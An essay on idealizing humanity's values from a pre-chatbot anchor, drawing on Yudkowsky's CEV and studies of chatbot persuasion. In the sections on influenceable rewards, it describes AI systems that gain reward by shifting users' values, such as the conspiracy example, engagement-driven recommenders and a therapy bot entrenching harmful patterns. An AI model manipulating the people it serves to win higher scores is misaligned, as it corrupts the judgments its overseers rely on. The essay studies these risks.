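# Idealizing the values of people as they were before AI chatbots

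## What the proposal is and where its parts come from

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a goal for a very powerful AI, called coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). The AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better, wherever those improved wishes agree. Idealization means working out what the improved wishes would be. It has to start from an actual group of people, called the extrapolation base, and Yudkowsky started from everyone alive. A variant would start from the population before AI chatbots came into wide use. The reason is that AI is now part of the channels through which people form their goals, as *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes, so it may already have influenced the values that are meant to direct it.

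Suppose that in early 2022 someone asks a woman called Ruth whether it is wrong to put an ageing father in a care home when she has a spare room, and she says it is. ChatGPT comes out that November, and Ruth starts regularly discussing family matters with chatbots. Asked again in 2026, she says it isn't wrong, because people are entitled to their own lives. She may have learned what dementia care at home involves, including the lifting and the broken nights, or she may have met a good argument. Or years of sympathetic replies that kept returning to her own needs may have worn down her conviction without giving her a reason against it. Ruth probably can't tell which happened. Designers who want an AI to act on her considered view must still choose whether to start from Ruth as she was in 2022 or as she is in 2026.

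The proposal is to begin with the Ruth of 2022, and to do the same for everybody. It has three steps:

1. Fix a cutoff date from before chatbots were in wide use.
2. Describe the people of that date: what they cared about, how strongly, and what sort of thing changed their minds.
3. Idealize their values forward, by working out what those people would want if they knew more, considered more arguments and understood themselves better.

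The pre-AI anchor is the population on the chosen date. The cutoff applies only to evidence about people's values. The Ruth of 2022 can learn about medical findings on dementia from 2026, because these are facts about the world and ignorance is one of the defects that idealization removes. She may also hear an argument that somebody first made in 2025. But the cutoff rules out treating the argument's popularity in 2025 as a sign that she would accept it, because chatbots may have made it popular.

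### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky introduces idealization with an example. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and gives him box A has done what he asked without helping him, because he wanted the diamond and will wish he had chosen box B. Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B even while he asks for box A.

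The step from request to volition is so short here that it is easy to miss. Yudkowsky then considers a much longer one, in which Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and asks what Fred's volition implies about the code of a safe AI. Fred would need years of education in both science and moral questions to answer, and that education could go several ways. Versions of Fred whose lives diverged by chance would probably write different AIs, and today's Fred might not recognize himself in any of them. Even so, he already has wishes that bear on the question. He would not want anyone to build a machine that covers the solar system in paperclips, even though he may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is.

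Yudkowsky calls the procedure that leads from a person to a volition the "dynamic". It takes in knowledge of the person's mind and whatever the AI knows about the world, and outputs an account of what the person would want. He points out that the name doesn't guarantee a sound procedure, since it could also be given to one that pictures a person as a potted plant and reads an answer from the waving leaves. The pre-AI anchor changes only whose minds the dynamic takes as input, so every difficulty in building the dynamic remains.

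### The clauses of CEV

Four phrases in Yudkowsky's definition describe the improvements the dynamic may make. One is that people "knew more", as in the cases of Fred and the boxes and Ruth and the facts about dementia. Another is that they "thought faster", which he stretches to include thinking better. His example is a man who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. With another week to think, the man would see and prefer a method that needs only three ropes and a teddy bear.

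The phrase "were more the people we wished we were" deals with motives. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to murder Steve and says the reason is that Steve hurts other people. An AI that could inspect Fred's mind would find that he simply hates Steve and made up the explanation. It would also find that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes one day to be free of it. With less hatred, Fred would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky therefore excludes the murder from Fred's volition, based on Fred's own standard. The same test could count against either the earlier or the later Ruth, since the earlier one may have been afraid of what the neighbours would say and the later one may have liked the flattery.

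The last clause is that people "had grown up farther together". People change by dealing with one another, so the dynamic has to model that too. Yudkowsky did not want it to extrapolate a person thinking alone in a padded cell. It may leave out social influences that people would judge not worth following (he mentions trash-talk television). This clause is awkward for the pre-AI anchor because the people of 2022 did go on growing up together, and chatbots took part in it. The anchor therefore cannot use that history as its guide to their values. It needs a hypothetical history in which the same people go on arguing and learning under influences they would accept.

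Another line of the definition, that wishes be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", helps identify those influences. It means that people's own views settle which of their desires and traits count. On that reading, the people of 2022 would have a say in whether long conversations with a machine belong in their moral growth. Some of them would presumably have allowed some conversations, so the proposal does not rule out learning from AI.

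The "coherent" in CEV refers to agreement between people. The AI acts where many people's idealized wishes agree. Yudkowsky considers how strong and clear the wishes are as well as how many people hold them, so a weak and confused preference among 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one among 10%.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky adds three measures of how far to trust a result, which he admits are ad hoc. Spread is unpredictability. For example, you may have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things that are random or that no one can compute. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone won't want the banana if he gets it but will complain indignantly if he doesn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to your present self. At short distance, you would readily agree once you heard the explanation. At medium distance, you would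 need extended education and argument before the conclusion looked obvious. At long distance, your present self would find it "blankly incomprehensible".

The more of these there is, the less the AI should do, and Yudkowsky wanted them to weaken "do this" much faster than "don't do that". Suppose our unimaginably distant future selves have an 80% chance of attaching huge value to cheesecake, for no reason we can follow. He thinks that is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, and probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Where spread and muddle grow too large, the machine leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, or shuts down, and does not guess. (Further on in the same essay he takes the rules about influence out of the core of the design, for fear that they would make it too hard to change.)

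With a pre-AI anchor, distance is measured from the person as they were at the cutoff date. A conclusion might therefore be close to Ruth as she was in 2022 and still look strange to her when she has to live with it.

### Individual minds, trends and forecasts

A reader named Christian Rovner asked Yudkowsky whether he meant to treat the volitions of current and historical humans as a data set and extend the trends. Yudkowsky said he instead meant a detailed model of each individual mind. The model would approximate inserting new knowledge into a person's mind, having them sit and think for a year, and seeing what they believe after growing up for fifty more. He allowed that much of the detail might make no difference to the collective result, and that even very crude modelling from little information might predict some of it. This concession matters more for a pre-AI anchor than it did for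 him, because he could imagine an AI reading a living brain, but nobody can go back and read the brains of 2022.

Extending a trend predicts what people will actually value. If acceptance of care homes had been rising for decades before 2022, a forecaster could have said that Ruth would probably come to accept them. That would leave open whether she changed her mind for any reason she would respect.

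Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, gives two reasons against asking an AI to predict what a civilization will think in a thousand years. The AI's own behaviour affects the answer, and even if the AI did nothing, people might by then have accidentally put themselves into permanent bliss while trying to modify their brains. Because not every change is an improvement, the article instead lists kinds of change that count as progress, namely those that come from learning facts, considering a larger set of arguments, or understanding oneself better. The third step of the proposal takes its wording from that list.

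### Where the anchor comes from

Arbital defines CEV over "currently existing humans", mainly because only living people can object to being left out. It also discusses adding mammals, other intelligent life in the universe and people who have died. The pre-AI anchor mostly means using living people as they were at an earlier date, an option Arbital does not discuss.

The moral theory behind CEV supports tying idealization to a moment, but not specifically to one before chatbots. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* treats "right" as fixed for a given person at a given moment. Its test case is a pill that would make you think it right to murder children in secret. On this theory, the pill would change what you do, but it would not make the murders right. From the point of view of Ruth in 2022, years of chatbot conversation could work wholly or partly like such a pill.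 But when Ruth says "right" in 2026, the word refers to what her 2026 mind would arrive at on reflection, and the theory does not oblige her to defer to her earlier self.

The same problem arises with a single user. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) describes an assistant that influences a user, Alice, until she eats unhealthily without guilt. "Final Alice" endorses the influence, while "initial Alice" might have found the outcome horrifying and the influence manipulative. Whether the assistant counts as aligned depends on which Alice has authority. The paper adapts the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step to collect reward. In the adapted version, the reward function represents Alice's preferences and can change over time, including as a result of the AI's actions. Researchers can use this model to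 state the choice between the two Alices precisely, but they still have to make that choice themselves.

Some designs in theoretical alignment research define an AI's user as the person they were just before the AI was switched on, so that the AI gains nothing by altering them afterwards. The pre-AI anchor applies the same idea to a whole population and a family of AIs.

An anchor is not enough by itself. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) limits an AI's influence relative to a baseline in which the AI does not intervene. The paper acknowledges that this baseline works for controlling manipulation but fails where people's existing preferences already encode discrimination, addiction or violence. It adds that once a designer models preference change explicitly, alignment stays underdetermined until someone specifies which changes are improvements. The proposal adds idealization to the anchor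 because idealization is one way to specify them.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have defended the combination in print. Its parts come from work published for other purposes, and Yudkowsky, who supplied the largest part, chose a different starting population.

### Four options

Two of the three main alternatives to the pre-AI anchor are a frozen target and a moving target. A frozen target is a set of values recorded at one date and followed without changes. A moving target is measured again as people change.

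| Option | Whose values | Idealized? | What the AI serves in Ruth's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen target | People at one recorded date | No | Her 2022 answer, permanently |
| Pre-AI anchor with idealization | People at a cutoff date before chatbots | Yes | What the Ruth of 2022 would conclude on reflection |
| Idealization from living people | People alive now | Yes | What the Ruth of 2026 would conclude on reflection |
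| Moving target | People at each new measurement | No | Her 2026 answer, then whatever she says next |

Ordinary practice can fall in the top or bottom row. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use people's judgments of an AI's answers to train a model of what people prefer, then use that model to train the AI. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes the aim as making the learned model diverge as little as possible from people's true preferences. The target is frozen if developers collect the judgments once and moves if they keep collecting them. The same paper cites the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who argued in 2019 that a person whose values change should choose by a weighted combination of past, present and future values. His proposal would give weight to both Ruths' values, and it fits none of the four rows.

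The two middle rows differ only in which people they start with. Both assume that those people's idealized wishes will agree on enough for an AI to act on. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which counts CEV among its forerunners, does not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to a coherent endpoint. If there is no such endpoint, moving the starting point back to 2022 will not produce one.

The middle rows also give the same answer whenever idealization removes the difference between their starting points. If Ruth changed her mind only because she found out what the nights are like, the earlier Ruth would change hers too on finding out, and the choice of date would make no difference. The date matters if chatbots changed how much weight she gives to duty relative to her own freedom, and if no further fact or argument would make the earlier and later Ruth agree. Yudkowsky's example of a hunter-gatherer,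 whose different possible educations lead to different AIs, is some reason to think such differences can last.

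## The case for starting from people before chatbots

Suppose Ruth rates her chatbot after every conversation. The Ruth of 2026, who feels no guilt about the care home, will probably give it better ratings than the Ruth of 2022 would have. A developer who trains the chatbot on those ratings then rewards it for the change in her, even if no one intended it. The case for the pre-AI anchor depends on both this incentive and evidence that chatbots have already begun to change what people think. Without that evidence, a designer could just as well start from people today.

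### How an AI gains by changing the values it serves

Micah Carroll and colleagues at Berkeley work through the incentive in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, using a man called Bob. At each step, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he is a conspiracy theorist by the next step. If it does nothing, he goes back to his original outlook. What the AI's action is worth depends on which Bob scores it:

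| Who gives the score | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob with his original outlook | +10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

Each version of Bob also scores policies for the times when he is the other version. The original Bob would not want the material even if he became a conspiracy theorist, and the conspiracy theorist would want it even if he stopped being one, so no policy is best by both sets of scores.

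Now suppose the designers add up the scores that Bob gives at the time. The paper's name for this total is real-time reward:

$$U_{\text{RT}} = R_{\theta_0}(a_0) + R_{\theta_1}(a_1) + \dots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(a_{H-1})$$

Here $H$ is the horizon, the number of steps the AI plans for, and $a_t$ is what the AI does at step $t$. (The paper's general formula also includes the state of the world, which never changes in Bob's case.) Bob's cognitive state, $\theta_t$, is anything in him that affects his judgment, such as his preferences, beliefs and mood, and $R_{\theta_t}$ is the score he would give in that state. The problem is that $\theta_t$ can change from one step to the next, so Bob may judge later steps differently from earlier ones.

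The first time the AI shows Bob the material, the original Bob is the judge and the AI loses 100. From the second step on, the judge is Bob as a conspiracy theorist, and the AI gains 100 each time it shows him the material. Over $H$ steps, the AI gets $-100 + 100(H-1)$ if it shows him the material at every step and $10H$ if it always leaves him alone.

| Horizon | Always leave Bob alone | Always show him the material |
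|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 10 steps | 100 | 800 |

Influence has the higher total at any horizon longer than two steps, and each extra step adds 90 to the gap. Training that maximizes the total will therefore tend to find this policy, even if nobody wants Bob to become a conspiracy theorist.

The numbers are invented, and the result depends on them. A forum post, *optimisation in manipulating humans engineered fanatics vs yes men*, describes the general pattern. An AI built to satisfy human preferences does best if people hold whichever preferences are easiest to score highly on, and rescaling one set of preferences can change which those are. If we divide all the conspiracy theorist's scores by 20, he still wants exactly the same things, but the AI gets only 5 a step from him and does better to leave the original Bob alone at every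 horizon. So the outcome depends on how scores from two different states of mind compare, and philosophers dispute whether such comparisons make sense. Having the original Bob object more strongly, in proportion to the horizon, wouldn't solve the problem because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, the other Bob could raise his own scores in reply, and the escalation would never end.

Some real systems come fairly close to the model. Recommender systems that learn by reinforcement usually count clicks or other engagement as reward. Each click comes from the user as they are at that moment, so the training maximizes something like real-time reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is more like a total in which the person at the end judges everything that came before. This is even worse for Bob, because a single step is enough to make changing him the higher-scoring choice. Showing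 him the material turns him into someone who scores it at +100, while leaving him alone earns +10.

Making the AI plan less far ahead would protect Bob, at least under real-time reward, but it wouldn't prevent every kind of influence, because some kinds are rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets a click now and loses users' trust later, and YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid it. The paper also proves a general result about irreversible changes under real-time reward. If the best long-run average score after the change is higher than the best one without it, influencing the person becomes optimal once the horizon is long enough.

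### Scoring by the values people start with

The obvious repair is to let the Bob of the first step judge everything. This gives the initial reward:

$$U_{\text{IR}} = R_{\theta_0}(a_0) + R_{\theta_0}(a_1) + \dots + R_{\theta_0}(a_{H-1})$$

If Bob begins with his original outlook, showing him conspiracy theories loses 100 at every step, even if he comes to enjoy them. Doing nothing earns 10, so the AI leaves him alone.

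Starting from people as they were before AI chatbots extends this protection to a whole population. The protection is incomplete because the AI might still gain by influencing how its developers interpret the old evidence.

The repair has a drawback if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the scoring starts. The policy that scores best is then to show him conspiracy theories forever and, if he stops believing them, to turn him back into a conspiracy theorist against his wishes at the time. Measuring his values again periodically may not help, because he will ask for more conspiracy theories as long as he believes them. The paper also gives a more realistic case, in which a therapy chatbot learns what a user called Charlie likes while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot keeps encouraging those patterns, even if he would have come to question them by himself.

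This problem is a reason to choose an early date. A snapshot of today's values would preserve any distortion chatbots have already caused, just as scoring by a converted Bob preserves his conversion. But a snapshot from 2022 would also preserve anything that was wrong with people then. The anchor relies on idealization to correct those flaws, while a plain initial reward has no such step.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing the judge, and two of the others try to avoid lock-in without idealizing anyone. One scores the AI by the values people would have had if it had never acted. That would let Charlie grow out of his bad patterns, but only as far as he would have without help. The other permits a policy only if the person would rate it at least as highly as inaction in every state of mind they could reach, which in Bob's case rules out everything except inaction.

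Judging an AI by the values people held in 2022 does not stop it from changing people, either. In an example that the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has always wanted to be a poet, even though it would not make him happy. An AI encourages him until he becomes one, and he then hates it. The AI did well by his original values, but it left him with different values and a life he dislikes. An AI that served the people of 2022 could do the same to their later selves as a side effect.

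The mathematics also doesn't show that the earlier self is the better judge. The paper describes an AI personal trainer whose user, Diana, is lying on the sofa looking at her phone. While she is tired, she doesn't want it to nudge her into exercise. Once she is energized, she is glad of the nudges and wants them even for times when she is tired. The scores and transitions are identical to Bob's, but many people who side with the original Bob will side with the energized Diana, so something outside the model must explain the difference. Idealization might explain it, since the tired Diana would perhaps accept the nudges if she thought it over, while the original Bob would presumably still refuse. The paper classifies CEV as "privileged reward", meaning that one chosen set of values is used to judge every step, and its main objection is that someone has to justify the choice.

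The incentive argument therefore supports a fixed judge, but that judge could come from any past date. An AI can't change what people valued in 2022 or what they valued this morning. Someone who prefers 2022 needs a reason to think that AI has changed people's values since then.

### Wording and subject matter

Chatbots may change how people express themselves and what they write about, their opinions on particular questions, or their basic values. Basic values are broad priorities, such as security, achievement and the welfare of others, that affect many choices. Any of these changes could count as evidence, but only a change in basic values would clearly give the people of 2022 and the people of today different starting points for idealization.

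*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether chatbots influence people's wording. In the study, 150 Americans discussed a stranger's dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, then typed their own advice in an editor that blocked pasting. The share of content words in a person's advice that also appeared in the chatbot's messages was 5 to 7 percentage points higher for their own conversation than for the same model's conversation with someone else about the same dilemma. People rarely copied phrases, but they reused the chatbot's words and some of its meaning.

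A similar effect may be visible across society. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, review evidence that writing styles are becoming less varied on Reddit and in scientific papers. They describe a loop in which models favour common phrasings, people absorb these, and human writing becomes more uniform. But some of the loss may occur simply because people post text that a chatbot wrote for them, which makes the writing on a site more uniform even if its users haven't changed.

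In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) looked for such a loop in the messages people write to chatbots. They used WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with OpenAI's GPT models through a mirror site over about a year. They reasoned that if models learn people's ideas, repeat them to users and then learn them again, the range of ideas in users' messages should shrink, and should shrink faster whenever a version trained on newer human data replaces an older one.

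To measure the range, the researchers set aside 97,809 conversations that looked like automated use of the site. They extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts at the tips and broad ones near the root. For the main analysis, they kept the 2.5% of concepts most concerned with morality, politics or religion. Their measure, lineage diversity, comes to

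$$D = 1 - \frac{\log \mathbb{E}\left[\,|T| / |T_{uv}|\,\right]}{\log |T|}$$

where $|T|$ is the size of the whole tree, $|T_{uv}|$ is the size of the smallest branch that holds both of two concepts $u$ and $v$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over randomly chosen pairs. If most pairs meet only at the root, the concepts have little to do with one another and $D$ is close to 1. If all the concepts are the same, $D$ is 0.

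The results are mixed. Among the value-laden concepts, diversity fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo, and both trends were statistically significant. The changes of model version gave clearer results. Most other influences on what people write change smoothly, so a sudden bend in the trend on the day of a switch suggests that the switch caused it. The trend bent downward at all three switches in the data, although one of these results was not very robust under other measures of diversity. Qiu and colleagues also followed the most active 1% of users, to check that the bends did not just reflect a change in who was using the chatbots. All six versions of this test pointed to a loss of diversity, but only two were statistically significant, and the one with the main measure fell just short ($p = 0.07$).

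Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. Even if the new versions did cause them, the study measured which concepts people mentioned, not what they thought about them. A user could change sides on assisted dying and still mention it as often as before, or stop mentioning it while her view stayed the same.

### Opinions and moral judgments

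The evidence on opinions is much stronger, because researchers have run large randomized experiments. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale before and after talking to one of 19 models. The statements covered 707 issues, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Models instructed to persuade typically moved people's ratings by roughly 8 to 12 points relative to a control group. In the experiment with a follow-up, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

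Voting preferences moved less. *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes similar experiments around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, Harris supporters who spent about six minutes with a pro-Trump chatbot moved almost four points towards him on a 100-point scale, while chatbots that agreed with a person had little effect. Lin and colleagues found that roughly a third of the shift lasted more than a month. One of the researchers told Scientific American that the shift was "not a huge effect". Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the same would happen in a real campaign (Nature Asia, 2025).

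People do not always notice the influence. *Reactive Writers* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which people used writing assistants that favoured one side of an issue. Both their writing and the attitudes they reported afterwards leaned towards that side, and they often did not realize why. Rahman and colleagues add that warning people about the bias did not reduce its effect.

These experiments show that AI can change opinions, but they are weak evidence for an earlier starting date. In the British study, the most successful instruction was to supply facts and evidence, which was 27% more persuasive than just telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Moral reframing, in which the model recasts an argument to fit the listener's moral values, did worse than that basic instruction. This suggests that the models mostly changed people's beliefs about the world rather than their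 values. Some of the new beliefs were false, since the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. But idealization corrects false beliefs and supplies true ones whichever date it starts from.

Moral judgments are closer to what the anchor is about. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly, on a nine-point scale. The participants then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their judgment, and four with a chatbot that kept to neutral subjects. When the first chatbot argued for a stricter view, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was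 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings of the cases in the neutral conversations hardly changed. Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. The persuasion had weak and inconsistent effects on how much punishment they thought the wrongdoers deserved.

The study is small, with 47 people at the follow-up and only 26 in the comparison that included stricter judgments. The result is also harder to interpret because the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, arguing for leniency when the first rating was above five and for strictness when it was below. Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people are asked again, even if nobody tries to persuade them. Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled out this explanation. The neutral cases alone cannot rule it out, because their average began near the middle and had little room to drift.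 Despite the title, the experiment measured verdicts on particular acts, and someone can become more lenient about a manager who promotes a relative without caring less about fairness.

### Basic values

Rahman and colleagues measured basic values as well as wording. They told the chatbots to help people think, but not to advocate any value or recommend a decision. Of the 200 participants, 50 were a control group who read a fixed AI-written list of considerations instead of talking to a chatbot. Everyone gave advice on three dilemmas in turn, with AI input only on the second. In one dilemma, which resembles Ruth's, a 23-year-old man who provides most of the care for a younger sibling with a learning disability has signed a lease on a flat two hours away.

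After each dilemma, participants filled in part of a questionnaire based on psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of values, rating from 1 to 6 how much they resembled the people in short descriptions. The researchers compared how much weight each participant gave to personal concerns, such as achievement and independence, with how much they gave to social ones, such as tradition and caring for others.

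Right after the conversations, the balance had shifted towards personal concerns by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than in the control group (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations), a moderate effect for a chat of about ten minutes. By the end of the next dilemma, in the same session, the difference from the control group was close to zero. The shift came mainly from higher ratings for achievement and power, and people did not report caring much less about others. Their values did not become more alike in direction. How much someone liked the chatbot did not predict how far their values shifted.

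This result gives the anchor little support, because a change that fades before the next task is no reason to distrust what people value today. But a single chat was unlikely to have a lasting effect. Basic values normally change over years, and no experiment has followed people through years of ordinary chatbot use. Rahman and colleagues cite a 30-minute exercise, without AI, whose effects on values were still detectable four weeks later, so short interventions can have lasting effects if they target values directly. In the chatbot experiment, the control group also read AI-written text, so the comparison doesn't measure any effect that such text has by itself.

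The direction of the shift may matter more than its size. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini come from different companies, yet all three moved people in nearly the same direction. Shifts in different directions would partly cancel in the population average, but a shared shift could move that average a long way if it built up over many conversations. It is unknown whether repeated shifts build up or fade each time. A shared shift could also move the average without making people more alike, so a search for falling diversity like the one in WildChat might miss it.

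There is good evidence that chatbots change people's wording, and very good evidence that they can change people's opinions when told to. For basic values, the evidence shows only a brief shift. A supporter of the anchor can still argue from caution, because by the time a lasting change in values became obvious, any new snapshot would contain it, and only the record of people before chatbots would be left for comparison. That is a good reason to preserve the record, but a weaker reason to let it direct a powerful AI.

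### Books, schools and television

By 2022, parents, schools, churches, novels, advertisers and decades of television had already shaped people's values. Carroll's paper lists marketing, political campaigning, therapy and education among the established ways of influencing people. If all these influences count as a normal part of forming one's values, excluding the influence of chatbots may seem arbitrary.

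If we excluded influences on people's values because of their strength, we would probably have to exclude schooling before chatbots, since a few minutes of chat influences people less than twelve years of school. Chatbots can still be more persuasive than some other media. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o moved people 41% more than a 200-word message by the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the figure was 52%. Lin and colleagues measured larger effects than are usual for video advertisements in campaigns.

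The better reply is that an AI can shape the standard by which it is judged. Developers judge and retrain an aligned AI by people's values, so an AI that changes those values may then look better aligned without behaving any better. A novelist who changes a reader's mind about marriage does not change the test that the novel has to pass. On this view, the people of 2022 are a suitable starting point because the system being designed did not influence their values, though those values can still be wrong in many ways.

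*The Lock-in Hypothesis* contains a simple mathematical model of the loop. It has $N-1$ users and one AI, all trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. The AI learns from the users' beliefs with a weight $\lambda_1$, and each user learns from the AI with a weight $\lambda_2$, where a weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. Users treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it partly consists of their own earlier beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice. The group settles on the truth if

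$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1 \lambda_2 \le 1$$

and otherwise the chance that it does so is zero. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 in each direction are enough to cross the line. In these terms a printed book has a $\lambda_1$ of zero. It may mislead its readers badly, but it doesn't learn from them, so the loop never starts. The model deals with a question that has a right answer, and values may not have one. Carrying the result over to them takes an extra assumption, namely that people would also mistake their own returning values for independent support.

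But the line between chatbots and everything else is less sharp than this suggests. Television producers watch their ratings, and governments run the schools that educate the voters who later judge them. Democracies have long lived with that loop, partly by limiting it with rival parties and a press that the government does not control. A chatbot's loop is tighter, because developers train the model directly on users' reactions, and a few models talk to a large part of the world. These are differences of degree, and they could justify limits on how chatbots influence people as easily as starting from the people of 2022. The reply also counts somewhat against the people of 2022, since recommender systems had been learning from their clicks for years by then.

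## The case for starting from people alive now

If recommender systems were already influencing people in 2022, then AI had already affected the population of that time, though less than it has affected today's. Supporters of starting from the 2022 population therefore have to show that it improves on CEV's own starting point, which is everyone alive now.

### Why CEV starts from the living

Yudkowsky wanted to give people no reason to fight over how the AI starts out. A project that extrapolated the wishes of only its own members, or of only one country, would give everyone else a reason to fight. He preferred to start with everyone alive at the time and let their idealized wishes decide whether others, such as chimpanzees, should have a say in the next round.

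Arbital also argues that "everyone alive" is a good candidate for a Schelling point, an option that people can settle on without bargaining because it stands out to all of them. It is simple and includes everybody in the current political process. Suppose Alice wants the AI to follow her idealized wishes and Bob wants it to follow his. Carol has no reason to back Alice unless she expects Alice's idealized wishes to be closer to her own, and then she might as well ask for her own to count too. Agreement is also easier while nobody knows what the idealized wishes will turn out to be. Arbital compares this to two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Each would object to an AI with the other's figure built in, but both could accept an AI that follows sound rules for weighing evidence.

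The dead are a difficult case because their idealized wishes are unlikely to be alien to ours, and some of them, such as the mathematician I. J. Good, helped to start the field. Arbital's example is Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction and died in 1964. He "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us" if he is left out, and if it would be fair to consult him, a supermajority of idealized living people can decide to include him.

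The same reasoning applies to the anchor. If it is wise to start from people as they were in 2022, the idealized Ruth of 2026, who understands what years of chatbot conversation did to her, can ask the AI to consult her earlier self, and the AI can do so if enough other people agree. But the idealized people of 2022 could also vote to hand the decision to their later selves. Either starting point can lead to the other, so a designer needs another reason to choose between them. Arbital favors starting from living people because they are here to protest.

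A commenter on the Arbital page disputes this reason, arguing that the natural way to prevent conflict is to give each person enough influence that they have no incentive to break the agreement. The commenter adds that equal shares would strip researchers, investors and regulators of most of their influence, and that these people are well placed to cause trouble. The commenter also doubts that any rule is a strong Schelling point, whether it counts the living, everyone who has ever lived, or people in proportion to their power.

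Arbital's case also rests on who will live in the future that the AI shapes. This is part of the reason it includes uncontacted tribes, who have never heard of AI and can't vote on it. It is a better argument against the anchor than the political one about who can cause trouble. Most people from 2022 are still alive, and the anchor includes them (people born since then are a separate problem). But it represents them as they used to be, even though the later Ruth is the one who has to live in the resulting world.

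### Answering to an earlier self

Ruth might accept an AI that knows better than she does and still object to one guided by her opinions from four years ago. In ordinary life, Yudkowsky would side with her. He thinks someone helping a friend should not go beyond what the friend would readily agree to. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter. Nor, he thinks, should anyone believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's volition while Fred protests.

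Yudkowsky says different precautions apply to an AI, and CEV can overrule what people currently say, though it starts from what they currently think. He compares a person's volition to a mountain that the extrapolation has to climb from the foothills of the current self. An AI that starts from the Ruth of 2026 could in principle explain its conclusion to her step by step, from things she already believes. If it starts from the Ruth of 2022, the explanation may depend on a conviction she has since given up.

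People do sometimes ask others to hold them to an earlier decision. A man going to a party gives a friend his car keys and tells her not to return them if he has been drinking. When he demands them at midnight, she can point to his earlier request. The people of 2022 left no such instructions about AI. Some might have wanted to, but the AI would have to infer that.

The anchor also interferes with Yudkowsky's plan for ending the arrangement. He hoped that as people became wiser, their actual decisions would come to match their extrapolated volitions, and direct voting could gradually take over without a special rule. This works if the voters are the same people whose volitions the AI extrapolates. With an anchor, living people could become very wise and still vote differently from the idealized people of 2022. Designers would then need a separate rule for when living people take over.

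Part of this objection applies to every form of idealization. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether people will come to agree about what a good future is, suggests that many people would find their idealized selves alien and ignore their advice. Even a good argument may fail to persuade someone who would need far more time and ability to follow it. The essay gives the example of trying to explain the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. Ruth may feel no closer to an idealized version of her 2026 self than to an idealized version of her 2022 self.

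A compromise would be to idealize from 2022 but let living people reject the result. Yudkowsky considers something similar, a "Last Judge" who looks at the predicted outcome and can only answer yes or no. He worries about giving the past a veto over the future, because Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, and even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. Under the compromise, the judge would instead come from the later population. Ruth would get some authority back, but if chatbots have distorted the judge's values, the judge could reject a good outcome.

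### The convergence dilemma

Opponents of the anchor can also argue that if idealization removes AI's influence on people's values, starting from living people is safe and the anchor is unnecessary. If idealization doesn't remove that influence, the choice of cutoff date helps determine what the AI does, and supporters have to explain why the date should matter so much.

There are some reasons to expect idealization to remove disagreement. Yudkowsky points out that people often disagree because they have made different guesses about facts, reasoned badly, or acted on impulses they would rather not have. Idealization should reduce all of these. The philosopher Michael Smith went further in 1994, arguing that moral debate has tended to end in agreement and that this is evidence that rational and informed people would converge.

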